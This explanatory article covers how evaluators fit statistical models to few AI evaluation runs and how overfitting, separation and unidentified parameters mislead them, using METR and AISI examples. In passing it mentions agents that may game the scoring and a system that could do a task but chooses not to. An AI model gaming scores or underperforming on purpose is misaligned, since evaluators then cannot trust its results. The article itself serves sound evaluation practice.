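# Overfitting when AI behaviour is inferred from few evaluation runs

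## Evaluation runs and models of AI behaviour

An AI evaluation is a test in which a developer, a government institute or an outside researcher gives an AI system a set of tasks and scores the results. The system may be a language model that answers questions, or an agent, which is a language model with tools that works through many steps on its own. Statisticians also use "model" to mean a set of equations that they fit to data. To avoid confusion, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses "model" only in the statistical sense, which is a useful convention to follow.

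The raw results of evaluation runs are mostly successes and failures, but the evaluator usually wants to infer what explains them, such as how able the AI system is, what it prefers, or how hard a task is. To do this, the evaluator uses a behavioural model, which gives the probability of each outcome from a set of parameters. Fitting the model means estimating those parameters from the results. Overfitting occurs when the estimates reflect chance features of those results, which makes predictions of new results worse. It is more likely with more parameters and less evidence, though the evidence is harder to count than the parameters.

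### The table of results

Most evaluation data fit into one long table. Each row is a run, meaning one attempt by one AI system at one task, and the columns give the AI system, the task, the run number and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Further columns can describe the task. Nguyen and Fithian use a table from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents on software tasks. It covers 26 AI systems and 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks, with an extra column for the time a skilled engineer needs for each task. Tables can have more layers. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes repeats within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains.

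Adding runs, tasks or AI systems to a table of evaluation results provides different kinds of information. More runs of the same task give a more precise estimate of how often a system succeeds at that task. More tasks give a more precise estimate of how the system performs on tasks of that kind, including ones nobody has tried. More systems help to separate hard tasks from easy ones, because every system that attempts a task adds evidence about how hard it is.

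Evaluators often confuse runs with tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write the variance of an average score over M tasks with N runs each as

v/M + q/(NM)

where v is the variance of the true success rates from task to task, and q is the average chance variation of a single run around its task's true rate. Extra runs shrink only the term with q. In their simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the average score is 0.48 with a standard error of 0.073. An evaluator who treats the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gets the same average and a standard error of 0.025, about a third of the right one. Endless further runs on those 20 tasks would bring the error down only to about 0.071.

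All this assumes that the evaluator cares about tasks beyond the 20. If only those 20 matter, the v term drops out and the standard error is about 0.020. Some studies concern a single task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) had coding agents repeat one task and estimated that detecting an upgrade of the underlying language model takes about 21 runs of each version, while telling the agents apart takes 39 to 113. It does not cover designs with many tasks and few attempts at each, which address a different question.

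### Likelihood, with ten runs and one success rate

AISI runs a simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI reported. The simplest behavioural model for this result has one parameter, a success rate p that is the same for every run, and it treats the runs as independent. The probability of exactly three successes in ten is then

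120 × p³ × (1 − p)⁷

where 120 is the number of ways to place three successes among ten runs. If we hold the result fixed and vary p, this expression is the likelihood of p. It comes to 0.06 at p = 0.1, 0.20 at p = 0.2, 0.27 at p = 0.3, 0.21 at p = 0.4 and 0.04 at p = 0.6.

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameter value that makes the observed results most probable. For three successes in ten runs, that probability peaks where 3/p equals 7/(1 − p), at p = 0.3. In this behavioural model, the estimate is always the number of successes divided by the number of runs. The peak is broad, since a true rate of 0.2 or 0.4 would make the same results only somewhat less probable than 0.3 does.

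The same method works for a whole table. The evaluator multiplies together the probabilities of all the rows' outcomes at given parameter values, then searches for the values that give the largest product. Software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the same answer. Multiplying is valid only if the runs are independent once the parameters are fixed. Nguyen and Fithian consider that assumption "certainly wrong" for METR's table, but add that the fitted success rates may still be sound.

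### A ladder of behavioural models

An evaluator could describe a single AI system's results on METR's 228 tasks with one parameter, its overall success rate. This behavioural model assigns the same chance of success to a two-minute task and a ten-hour task, so it would be a poor predictor of how the system does on either.

A behavioural model that gives each of the 228 tasks its own rate has 228 parameters. No other model that treats runs as independent can fit the observed results on those tasks more closely, but this model gives no prediction for a 229th task.

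A curve over difficulty links the tasks together. METR's original version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where t is the human time for the task, a sets the general level of success and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. That makes two parameters. METR reads an AI system's time horizon off this curve, as the task length at which predicted success is 50%. If the evaluator has no outside measure of difficulty such as human time, an item-response model estimates the difficulties from the results too, at the price of about one parameter per task.

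Profiles are more complex models. They give the AI system several abilities (planning, coding and knowledge of a field, say) instead of one general level, and each task requires each ability to some degree. Preference profiles are similar, but the outcome column holds a choice between options. Each option has a value for the AI system, and the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their values. With 50 options there are 49 free parameters, because adding the same amount to all 50 values doesn't change the choice probabilities.

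| Behavioural model | Parameters, one AI system | Parameters, 26 AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One success rate per AI system | 1 | 26 |
| One rate per task and AI system | 228 | 5,928 |
| Curve over human time | 2 | 52, or 27 if all share one slope |
| Three abilities, task demands already rated | 3 | 78 |
| Three abilities, task demands estimated too | 687 | 762 |

The counts are for the case where every AI system attempts all 228 tasks, and the last row includes a few parameters that the choice of scale would fix. A profile has few parameters to estimate if experts have rated the task demands beforehand, but if the evaluator must estimate the demands from the same runs, a profile for one AI system has three times as many parameters as there are tasks.

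Evaluators accept these drawbacks partly because they want to explain an AI system's results. A success rate of 30% could come from a system that solves every short task and no long ones, one that lacks a particular skill, or one that could do the work but tends to choose not to. Each case calls for a different response from whoever decides whether to release the system, and the success rate alone cannot show which case applies.

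The other reason is prediction, since most of the tasks that matter after release are not in the table. Luettgau and colleagues want parameter estimates that carry over to future evaluations of the same AI system, and they propose a hierarchical model, in which the estimate for each task depends partly on the estimates for related tasks. AISI's summary of *HiBayES* also lists predicting behaviour in real-world use as a goal. A curve or a profile can give a number for an untested task once someone states the task's length or demands, but that number may be inaccurate.

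### Why runs are few

Repeating a question with a one-line answer costs almost nothing, but an agent task can take hours and use millions of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Kapoor and colleagues, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering 9 AI systems on 9 benchmarks. The average run cost less than $2, but the total paid for only one pass through each benchmark by each system. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight passes would cost roughly $320,000. It also estimates that a single evaluation on PaperBench, where agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

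One attempt per problem has become normal on expensive benchmarks. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open mathematical problems with a budget of $300 per problem. Epoch AI (2026), which runs the benchmark, allows each system one attempt per problem and 72 hours of working time. One attempt at all 68 problems would cost $20,400 at the full budget.

Some evaluators limit repeat runs. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimated that three passes for every combination in its design would cost about $7,500, and ran only one pass for 15 of the 24 combinations that tested a cost-saving method. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by GPT-6, repeated only the tasks whose scores varied most. Its 111 runs over 42 tasks gave a steadier overall score than three runs of every task (126 in total) would have.

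Evaluation runs require money, working infrastructure and people to check them. With a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, AISI paid about $10 per run on average in its cyber tests, and always less than $60. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, around 1,000 in all. In theory these finish in about a day, but in practice the process takes at least one to two weeks because systems break, tasks need fixing and human reviewers must look at runs in which the agent may have gamed the scoring.

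Small differences between agents take many repeated runs to detect. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, calculate that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine passes per agent, and one percentage point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of passes needed. A gain of ten points, by contrast, may show up in a single pass. Five repeats are often too few to detect small differences. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 combinations of settings five times each on every task, and the 95% confidence interval for a combination's mean score was still wide.

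### Why the number of runs overstates the evidence

If an agent attempts one task eight times and succeeds every time, evaluators learn a good deal about that task. They learn not much more about other tasks of that kind than they did from the first run, since the task may be an easy one. Outcomes on the same task are correlated because the runs share whatever makes it easy or hard.

The effective number of observations puts a figure on this. Let each of n runs have variance s², and let any two of them have correlation r. The variance of their average is then (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r), whereas k independent runs would give s²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

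n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r = 0, all n runs count in full, and if r = 1, they count as one. With n = 8 and r = 0.5, the result is 8/4.5, or about 1.8. Doubling to sixteen runs raises it to only 1.9, and it cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 2, however many runs are added. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the same divisor to the total number of runs in a table when each task has the same number. If r were 0.5, a thousand runs, six per task, would be equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

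The formula also accounts for most of the gap in Milletarì and Kundu's simulation. They drew the true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, which makes r equal to one third. Twenty runs of a task then count as only 2.7 independent runs, and the 400 runs in the table count as about 55.

The value of r varies a lot between settings, so it has to be estimated from data. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) recommends using the existing log of runs and reporting the effective number of runs next to the nominal one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Different questions can be as strongly correlated as repeated runs. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance,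 each underlying rule generates about 45 questions, and the correlation between questions from the same rule is close to 0.9. This reduces the effective number of questions to about 130 and widens the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5.

The discount applies to conclusions about tasks in general; for the success rate on one particular task, every independent run of it counts in full. The formula corrects a variance, so putting the effective number into a likelihood like the one for ten runs above is only a rough approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task, is better.

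METR's data show that runs on the same task can be far from independent, given only the task information that a behavioural model uses. Nguyen and Fithian counted how often one AI system's runs on one task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent and a curve predicted their success from the time the task takes a person, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous, but 83% were. The 60% figure also assumes that the curve gives the right probability for every task, and this assumption is probably the one that fails. Two tasks that each take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, and runs on the easier one will agree without influencing one another.

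METR's figures for GPT-5, whose time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, fit this reading. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six independent runs would all have had the same result about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian therefore add a correlation parameter to one of their models, which gives less weight to an AI system's results on a task it attempted many times.

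## Why the best-fitting model can be wrong when runs are few

Evaluation results always partly reflect chance, and a model with enough parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood, will fit the chance variation as well as the underlying behaviour. Ten runs are enough to demonstrate this problem.

### Ten tasks, one run each

Suppose an AI system attempts ten tasks once each. Its true success rate is 0.7 on every task, the runs are independent, and seven of them succeed. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate fits two behavioural models. One has a single success rate for all ten tasks. Maximum likelihood sets this rate to 0.7, which gives a log-likelihood (in natural logarithms) of

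7 × log 0.7 + 3 × log 0.3 ≈ −6.1

The other model gives each task its own rate. Maximum likelihood sets the rate to 1 for the seven tasks the system passed and 0 for the three it failed. Every observed outcome then has probability 1, so the log-likelihood is 0, and no model can fit better. The observed results are about 450 times as probable under this model as under the fitted shared rate.

If the AI system attempts the same ten tasks again, the per-task model predicts exactly the same results as before. But each of the seven passed tasks has a 0.3 chance of failing this time, and each of the three failed tasks has a 0.7 chance of passing. The model is wrong on 7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 4.2 tasks on average. An evaluator who used the shared rate and predicted that every task would pass would be wrong on 3 on average. The mean squared error, meaning the average squared difference between the predicted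 probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.42 for the per-task model and 0.21 for the shared rate.

The per-task model does even worse on log-likelihood. The chance that all ten results match the first round is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 1 in 450. If any result changes, the model's log-likelihood on the repeat is minus infinity, because it gives any change a probability of zero.

Seven successes in ten happens to match the true rate, which flatters the shared-rate model. Another first round might have given it an estimate of 0.6 or 0.9. Suppose more generally that the evaluator fits k rates to n tasks, with each rate covering an equal number of tasks. Averaged over all possible first rounds, the mean squared error is

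0.21 × (1 − k/n) on the runs used for fitting

0.21 × (1 + k/n) on a repeat of the same tasks

Fitting one rate to all ten tasks gives an error of 0.189 on the observed runs and 0.231 on new runs. With five rates the errors are 0.105 and 0.315, and with ten they are 0 and 0.42. Each extra rate lowers the first error and raises the second by the same amount, because the tasks have no real differences for it to capture.

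Real tasks differ, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed, and when they do, the per-task model can predict better than a shared rate. If a third of the tasks had a true rate of 1, a third had 0 and the rest had 0.5, copying each task's first result would give a mean squared error of about 0.17 on the next run, compared with 0.25 for a shared rate of 0.5. The per-task model's log-likelihood would still be minus infinity if even one result changed. Whether a model overfits therefore depends on how much the tasks really vary, as well as on the number of parameters and runs, and with one run per task the evaluator can't tell real variation from luck.

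### How far the fit overstates the prediction

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike calculated that a model's log-likelihood on the data used to fit it exceeds its expected log-likelihood on new data by an average of about one unit per parameter. Kitagawa (2025) outlines the derivation in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*.

Write ℓ(θ) for the log-likelihood of the observed data at parameter values θ, and m(θ) for its expected value on a new data set of the same size. Let θ̂ be the values that fit the observed data best, and θ₀ the values that would predict new data best. The evaluator can compute ℓ(θ̂) but wants to know m(θ̂). The difference between them splits into three parts:

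ℓ(θ̂) − m(θ̂) = [ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀)] + [ℓ(θ₀) − m(θ₀)] + [m(θ₀) − m(θ̂)]

The middle bracket averages zero because θ₀ does not depend on which data the evaluator collected. The first bracket cannot be negative because θ̂ maximises ℓ, and the last cannot be negative because θ₀ maximises m. A smooth curve is nearly a parabola close to its peak, so with one parameter, each of these two brackets is about half the curvature at the peak times the squared distance between θ̂ and θ₀. In large samples that squared distance averages one divided by the curvature, so the curvature cancels and each bracket averages one half. With k parameters each averages k/2, and the total gap is k. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) derives the same total from the same two halves.

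Akaike's information criterion subtracts this gap from ℓ(θ̂) and multiplies the result by −2, which gives −2ℓ(θ̂) + 2k. The evaluator picks the model with the lowest value. In the ten-task example, the shared rate scores 14.2 and the per-task model scores 20, so the evaluator correctly picks the shared rate.

The shared rate also allows a direct check of the gap. With a true rate of 0.7 and ten runs, the average gap is about 0.89 when the first round includes at least one success and one failure, close to Akaike's figure of 1. But about 2.8% of first rounds are all successes. The fitted rate is then 1, which gives any later failure a probability of zero and makes the gap infinite. The per-task model's gap is always infinite, because each of its fitted rates is 0 or 1. Akaike's deduction of ten units is far too small for that model, even though the resulting ranking is correct.

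Akaike's approximation needs many observations for each parameter, since otherwise θ̂ can be too far from θ₀ for the parabola to be accurate. The log-likelihood must be smooth, with a single peak at finite parameter values. The observations must be independent, and the new data must come from the same process as the old. The model must also be able to match that process, at least closely. Kitagawa measured the effect of breaking this last condition by fitting a normal distribution, which has two parameters, to simulated data. When the data were normal, the true gap was 2.27 with 25 observations and 2.06 with 100. When they came from a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often, the gap was 3.87 with 25 observations and stayed near 3.5 with 1,600.

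Correlated runs violate the independence condition, which causes an error in the same direction. With eight runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, the estimate of a shared success rate has 4.5 times the variance it would have if the runs were independent. If the new data come from new tasks, the gap grows by the same factor, from about 1 to about 4.5 for a single parameter. An evaluator who treated the runs as independent would deduct much too little for each parameter and choose a model with too many parameters.

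### When parameters approach observations

For linear models with normally distributed noise, the gap has an exact formula, which Hurvich and Tsai published in 1989. With n observations and k parameters, including the variance of the noise, the gap is

k × n/(n − k − 1)

*Corrected Akaike information criterion* (JoramSoch, 2022) gives the usual form of the correction, which adds (2k² + 2k)/(n − k − 1) to Akaike's criterion. This is equivalent to multiplying Akaike's penalty of 2k by n/(n − k − 1). When the number of observations n is much larger than the number of parameters k, that fraction is close to 1 and the corrected criterion is nearly the same as Akaike's. With ten observations, the two diverge quickly as k grows.

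| Parameters (k) | Akaike's gap | Exact gap, linear model, 10 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 20 |
| 8 | 8 | 80 |
| 9 | 9 | infinite |

The derivation in *Correcting the corrected AIC* (DelSole and Tippett, 2021) shows where the denominator comes from. A linear model with many coefficients passes close to every observed point, so the leftover errors are small and the fitted noise variance is too low. The log-likelihood of new data divides the squared prediction errors by that fitted variance. With M coefficients, the average of one over the fitted variance is n/(n − M − 2) times one over the true variance, and this factor grows without limit as M approaches n − 2. The model therefore gives far too low a probability to new errors of ordinary size. The per-task model in the ten-task example has an extreme form of the same fault, because its fitted rates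 of 0 and 1 treat every outcome as certain.

DelSole and Tippett simulated 10,000 data sets of ten observations each, in which three coefficients mattered. They used Akaike's original criterion and a corrected version to choose among seven models with one to seven coefficients. With the original criterion, the chosen model had too many coefficients in 67% of cases and was the largest of the seven in 34%. With the corrected version, the chosen model had too many coefficients in only 3% of cases.

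The correction assumes that the noise is normal and that one of the candidate models is true, so it doesn't apply exactly to results that are only successes and failures. It also assumes that the new data have the same predictor values as the old, which in an AI evaluation would mean new runs of the same tasks. For tasks with new predictor values, DelSole and Tippett derive a larger penalty.

### Perfect separation and infinite slopes

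Even two parameters can be too many to fit from a few runs. Suppose an AI system attempts six tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes. It passes the first three and fails the rest. The evaluator fits METR's two-parameter curve to these results to estimate the system's time horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

If the 50% point is at 5.7 minutes, halfway between 4 and 8 on the logarithmic scale, the likelihood of the six results is 0.22 with a slope b of 1, 0.48 with a slope of 2, 0.85 with a slope of 5 and 0.99 with a slope of 10. A steeper slope always moves the predicted probability of success closer to 1 for the three short tasks, which the AI completed, and closer to 0 for the three long ones, which it failed. The likelihood therefore keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the slope is infinite.

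The 50% point has no single estimate either. Moving it to 4.5 minutes and setting the slope to 50 gives a likelihood of 0.9998, and any other point between 4 and 8 minutes fits as well with a steep enough slope. Software still has to stop at one value, which will probably be about 5.7 minutes because these results are symmetric. The true time horizon could also lie outside the range from 4 to 8 minutes. With a 50% point of 3 minutes and a slope of 1, the same six results would have a probability of 0.15, which is too high to rule out that time horizon.

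Statisticians call this separation. It occurs when some weighted combination of the predictors splits the successes from the failures without a mistake. Candès and Sur (2018) explain in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that a finite estimate exists only if successes and failures overlap. Overlap at a single task length isn't enough. If the AI system tried the 8-minute task again and passed, that task would have one success and one failure, but a vertical drop at exactly 8 minutes would still fit best, which is called quasi-complete separation. For the slope to be finite, the system must pass at least one task that is longer than one it failed.

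*Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) works through an almost identical case with eight observations, four failures followed by four successes. As with the per-task model, the fitted distribution allows only the outcome that occurred. Fitted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 in a curve of this type are therefore a warning sign. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) treats them as evidence that a coefficient is diverging, not that the true probability is 0 or 1.

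Signs of this problem can be hard to spot. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) analyses a survey of 659 people about trips to a Texan lake. Everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had visited it, so the true maximum likelihood estimate for the effect of the fee is infinite. Standard software gave an estimate of 16 with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst could read that as "no effect" and drop the best predictor in the data. A second type of curve, fitted to the same survey, gave an effect of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.08. Those numbers look normal, and the only hint of trouble was the warnings that appeared during fitting.

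Complete separation is more common when runs are few. *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), on a statistical method for dose-finding trials, reports 10,000 simulations in which the treatment had no effect. Complete separation occurred in 18% of them with 49 participants, in 3.4% with 98 and in none with 490. The number of predictors matters as much. Candès and Sur describe an older result by Thomas Cover that, when outcomes are coin flips and the sample is large, separation becomes almost certain once there are more than half as many predictors as observations. They put the threshold at about a quarter when 90% of outcomes are successes, and it falls further when the predictors influence the outcome. If an evaluator rated tasks on 40 features and had 100 runs with 90 successes, separation would be likely even if none of the features mattered.

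Infinite estimates can occur even in large data sets. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) found them in one with 5.5 million observations and only 37 predictors. A single rare category is enough to cause an infinite estimate if all its members have the same outcome.

Rusch and colleagues point out that more data help if the separation arose by chance in the sample. If the AI system in the six-task example really has a gradual slope, repeated runs will eventually include a failure on a short task and a success on a longer one, and the estimates will become finite. If it always passes tasks up to some length and always fails longer ones, more runs of the same six tasks will only repeat the first results. The evaluator would have to add tasks of 5, 6 and 7 minutes to narrow down the time horizon. A penalty or prior that disfavours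 extreme slopes also gives finite estimates, but they then depend partly on the penalty or prior.

### More runs, or different runs

Overfitting shrinks as data of the same kind accumulate. If the AI system in the ten-task example runs each task m times, the per-task model's mean squared error on the next run is 0.21 × (1 + 1/m). The error falls from 0.42 with one run per task to 0.231 with ten and 0.212 with a hundred, which is barely above the minimum of 0.21.

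This works because the number of parameters stays at ten. If the evaluator instead adds ten new tasks with one run each, the per-task model gains ten parameters and the error stays at 0.42. Item-response models have a milder version of this problem, since every new question adds at least one parameter. For example, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses a model with two parameters per item and has results from 24 AI systems. New questions add evidence about the old ones only by improving the estimates of the systems' abilities.

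An unidentified parameter is a different problem, and no number of further runs of the same kind solves it. Suppose every task in an evaluation needs planning and coding in equal measure, and the evaluator uses the behavioural model

log(p/(1 − p)) = u + v

where u is the AI system's planning ability and v its coding ability. Seven successes in ten give an estimate of 0.85 for the sum. The pairs (0.85, 0), (0, 0.85) and (10, −9.15) all fit equally well, although they describe completely different AI systems. With 7,000 successes in 10,000 independent runs, the standard error of the sum falls from 0.69 to 0.02, but u on its own could still be any number.

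This model predicts well as long as new tasks also need both skills equally, so an evaluator who tested it on held-out data from such tasks, or compared it with a rival by cross-validation, would find nothing wrong. But u is unreliable as a finding about planning or as a way to predict success on a task that needs planning alone. To determine u, the evaluator needs a different kind of task, such as one that needs only planning. If the AI system succeeds half the time on those tasks, u is 0 and v must be 0.85.

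Some unidentified parameters are harmless, such as the overall level of the values in a preference profile. The evaluator can fix one option's value at zero without losing anything of interest. The split between u and v does matter, because it is the reason for fitting an ability profile. Similarly, if a task has several stages and the evaluator records only whether the whole task succeeded, many combinations of failure rates at each stage would explain the results equally well.

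Akaike's gap depends on how many independent ways a model's predictions can change, which can be fewer than the number of parameters in its formula. The model with u and v makes the same predictions as a model with a single rate, so its gap is about 1. Counting both parameters would penalise it twice for one degree of freedom.

A parameter can be identified and still be almost impossible to estimate in practice. Suppose half the tasks weight planning ability u at 1.1 and coding ability v at 0.9, and the other half reverse the weights. The log-odds of success are then u + v plus or minus 0.1 × (u − v), so the difference between the abilities affects the results a tenth as strongly as their sum. With 1,000 independent runs and success rates near 0.7, the standard error is about 0.07 for the sum and 0.7 for the difference. Estimating the difference as precisely as the sum would take 100 times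 as many runs. Adding tasks that need mostly one skill would give the same precision with far fewer runs.

### Neural networks with more parameters than data

Large neural networks seem to contradict this. They can have more parameters than training examples, fit every example exactly, noise included, and still predict new cases well, which researchers call benign overfitting. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes a related pattern called double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the classical theory predicts, but can fall again once the network is large enough to fit all the training data. An evaluator might therefore ask why overfitting should be a concern for a behavioural model with a few hundred parameters.

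Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already explains these results and that simple models can reproduce them. One of his examples fits a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and penalises the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, but the penalty selects the straight line because its higher coefficients are all zero. In a test with terms up to the 15th power, the penalised polynomial predicted as well as or better than both a simple quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of the same size, whatever the amount of data. On this view, the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity, and it matters more which of the many possible fits the method favours.

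Networks often get this preference for simple fits without an explicit penalty. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the parameters in small steps that improve the fit, and the result depends on where it starts. Among all the perfect fits, it tends to reach simple ones, such as those with small parameter values. This tendency is called implicit regularisation, and it helps prediction if the simple fits are also close to the truth. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) notes that there are only partial results so far, for simplified models, on why it works so well in deep learning.

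A model that fits its data perfectly can still predict well, but only in some settings. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reviews linear regression with more parameters than data points, where the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients predicts nearly as well as possible, but only if the predictors vary together in certain ways. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, cannot both overfit and generalise well unless the sample grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds double descent in these models at finite sizes, but the overfitting is harmless only in the special case that amounts to ordinary regression.

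The objection also rests on confusing two kinds of prediction. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces much of the apparent conflict to the fact that classical statistics is often used to predict new outcomes for the same cases, while machine learning is used to predict outcomes for new cases. In the ten-task example, any model that reproduces all ten results exactly has a mean squared error of 0.42 on a repeat of those tasks, regardless of how many parameters it has or how the evaluator fitted it. Benign overfitting can only help with other tasks. A network may match the noise at its training points and still give sensible predictions between them. To predict an eleventh task in this way, a model needs information about how the tasks resemble one another, which a model with a separate rate for each task doesn't have.

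Few runs limit what any preference for simplicity can guarantee. Wilson uses a bound on the error on new cases, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

true error ≤ observed error + √((log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here errors lie between 0 and 1, n is the number of independent observations, and P is the prior weight that the evaluator gave the chosen hypothesis before seeing the data. The number of parameters doesn't appear, which supports Wilson's argument, but n does. With ten observations and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.39 even for a hypothesis with all the prior weight. With 1,000 observations, the added term is only 0.07 for a hypothesis with a prior weight of about one in a thousand.

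Even where implicit regularisation makes predictions excellent, it gives an evaluator no reason to trust individual parameters. In the model with planning ability u and coding ability v, the fit depends only on their sum, so each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount. If both start at 0, they end at 0.42 each, which is the pair with the smallest values that fits seven successes in ten. If u starts at 3 and v at 0, they end at 1.92 and −1.08. Both pairs predict a success rate of 0.7 on every task, so the starting point alone determines whether the fitted model describes an all-round AI system or a strong planner that can hardly code.

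If gradient descent always starts from zero, the answer is reproducible but still arbitrary, because it depends on the units chosen for each ability. Suppose the evaluator measures coding ability in units twice as large, so that the log-odds become u + 2w. Gradient descent now ends at u = 0.17 and w = 0.34. On the old scale, coding ability is 0.68, four times the planning ability, though the runs and the predictions are the same as before.

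## How overfitting is detected

In the ten-task example, the per-task model matches the first round of results perfectly but predicts a second round badly. An evaluator cannot detect this from the quality of the fit, and so has to test a behavioural model on results that were not used to fit it. New runs provide the best test. If they cost too much, the evaluator can use cross-validation to do a similar test with the runs already in the table.

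The evaluator splits the results into K parts, fits the model to all but one part, and scores its predictions for the part left out. The evaluator repeats this until each part has been left out once. When each part is a single result, the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

Each round uses only part of the evaluator's data, so the score is slightly pessimistic. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) gives a correction, which matters only when data are few. The random split is often a bigger problem. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) compared scores from ten-part splits with exact leave-one-out scores on small regression problems. A single split missed the exact score by 1.0 to 1.6 units of log-likelihood, and averaging over ten splits cut the error to about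 0.4.

### What to hold out

Suppose an AI system attempts ten tasks four times each, always passing eight and always failing the other two. One behavioural model uses one success rate for all tasks. The other uses a separate rate for each task, and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each task's count to keep the rates away from 0 and 1.

If the evaluator holds out one run at a time, the per-task model still sees the other three runs of the same task, which all had the same result. It therefore gives that result a probability of 4/5. If the evaluator holds out all four runs of a task together, the model has only the two imaginary runs to go on and predicts 1/2. The mean squared errors are:

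| Held out | Shared rate | One rate per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Whole tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The ranking reverses. When the evaluator wants to predict results on new tasks, holding out single runs leaks the answer, because other runs of the same task remain in the data. For predicting a fifth run of the same ten tasks, though, the per-task model is better and the first row is the right comparison.

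Holding out whole tasks can still leak information if the table includes near-copies of them. Nguyen and Fithian therefore divide METR's 79 task families into five groups of about equal size and always hold out a whole group. Their scores measure how well a model predicts results on tasks from families it was not fitted to.

To test whether a model will predict the next AI system's results, an evaluator should hold out whole systems. A held-out system has no results from which to estimate its ability, so the evaluator can either predict its ability from something else, such as its release date, or estimate it from some of the system's tasks and score the model's predictions on the rest.

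Holding out larger units makes the test stricter but leaves fewer units. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, expect the reliability of the error bars to depend on the number of groups, not the number of observations, when each held-out group gets one joint score. If the observations in a group get separate scores, reliability should depend on how much the groups differ. Nguyen and Fithian cautiously compute their confidence intervals from 79 families rather than from thousands of runs. An evaluator with 20 tasks from four families would have only four units, which is too few for a meaningful test.

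### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a predicted probability and an outcome into a number. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so higher is better. If a model predicts success with probability 0.8, it scores −0.22 for a success and −1.61 for a failure. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The same prediction gets 0.04 for a success and 0.64 for a failure. The average Brier score is the mean squared error of the earlier examples.

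Both rules are proper, which means that no prediction has a better expected score than the true probability. If the true rate is 0.7 and the model predicts q, the expected Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

which is lowest at q = 0.7. The absolute difference between prediction and outcome looks like a natural alternative, but its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. It rewards a model for being overconfident, which is the usual fault of an overfitted model. On a repeat of the ten tasks, the shared rate of 0.7 and the per-task model would tie with an average absolute error of 0.42. Counting correct predictions isn't much help either, since a prediction of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99.

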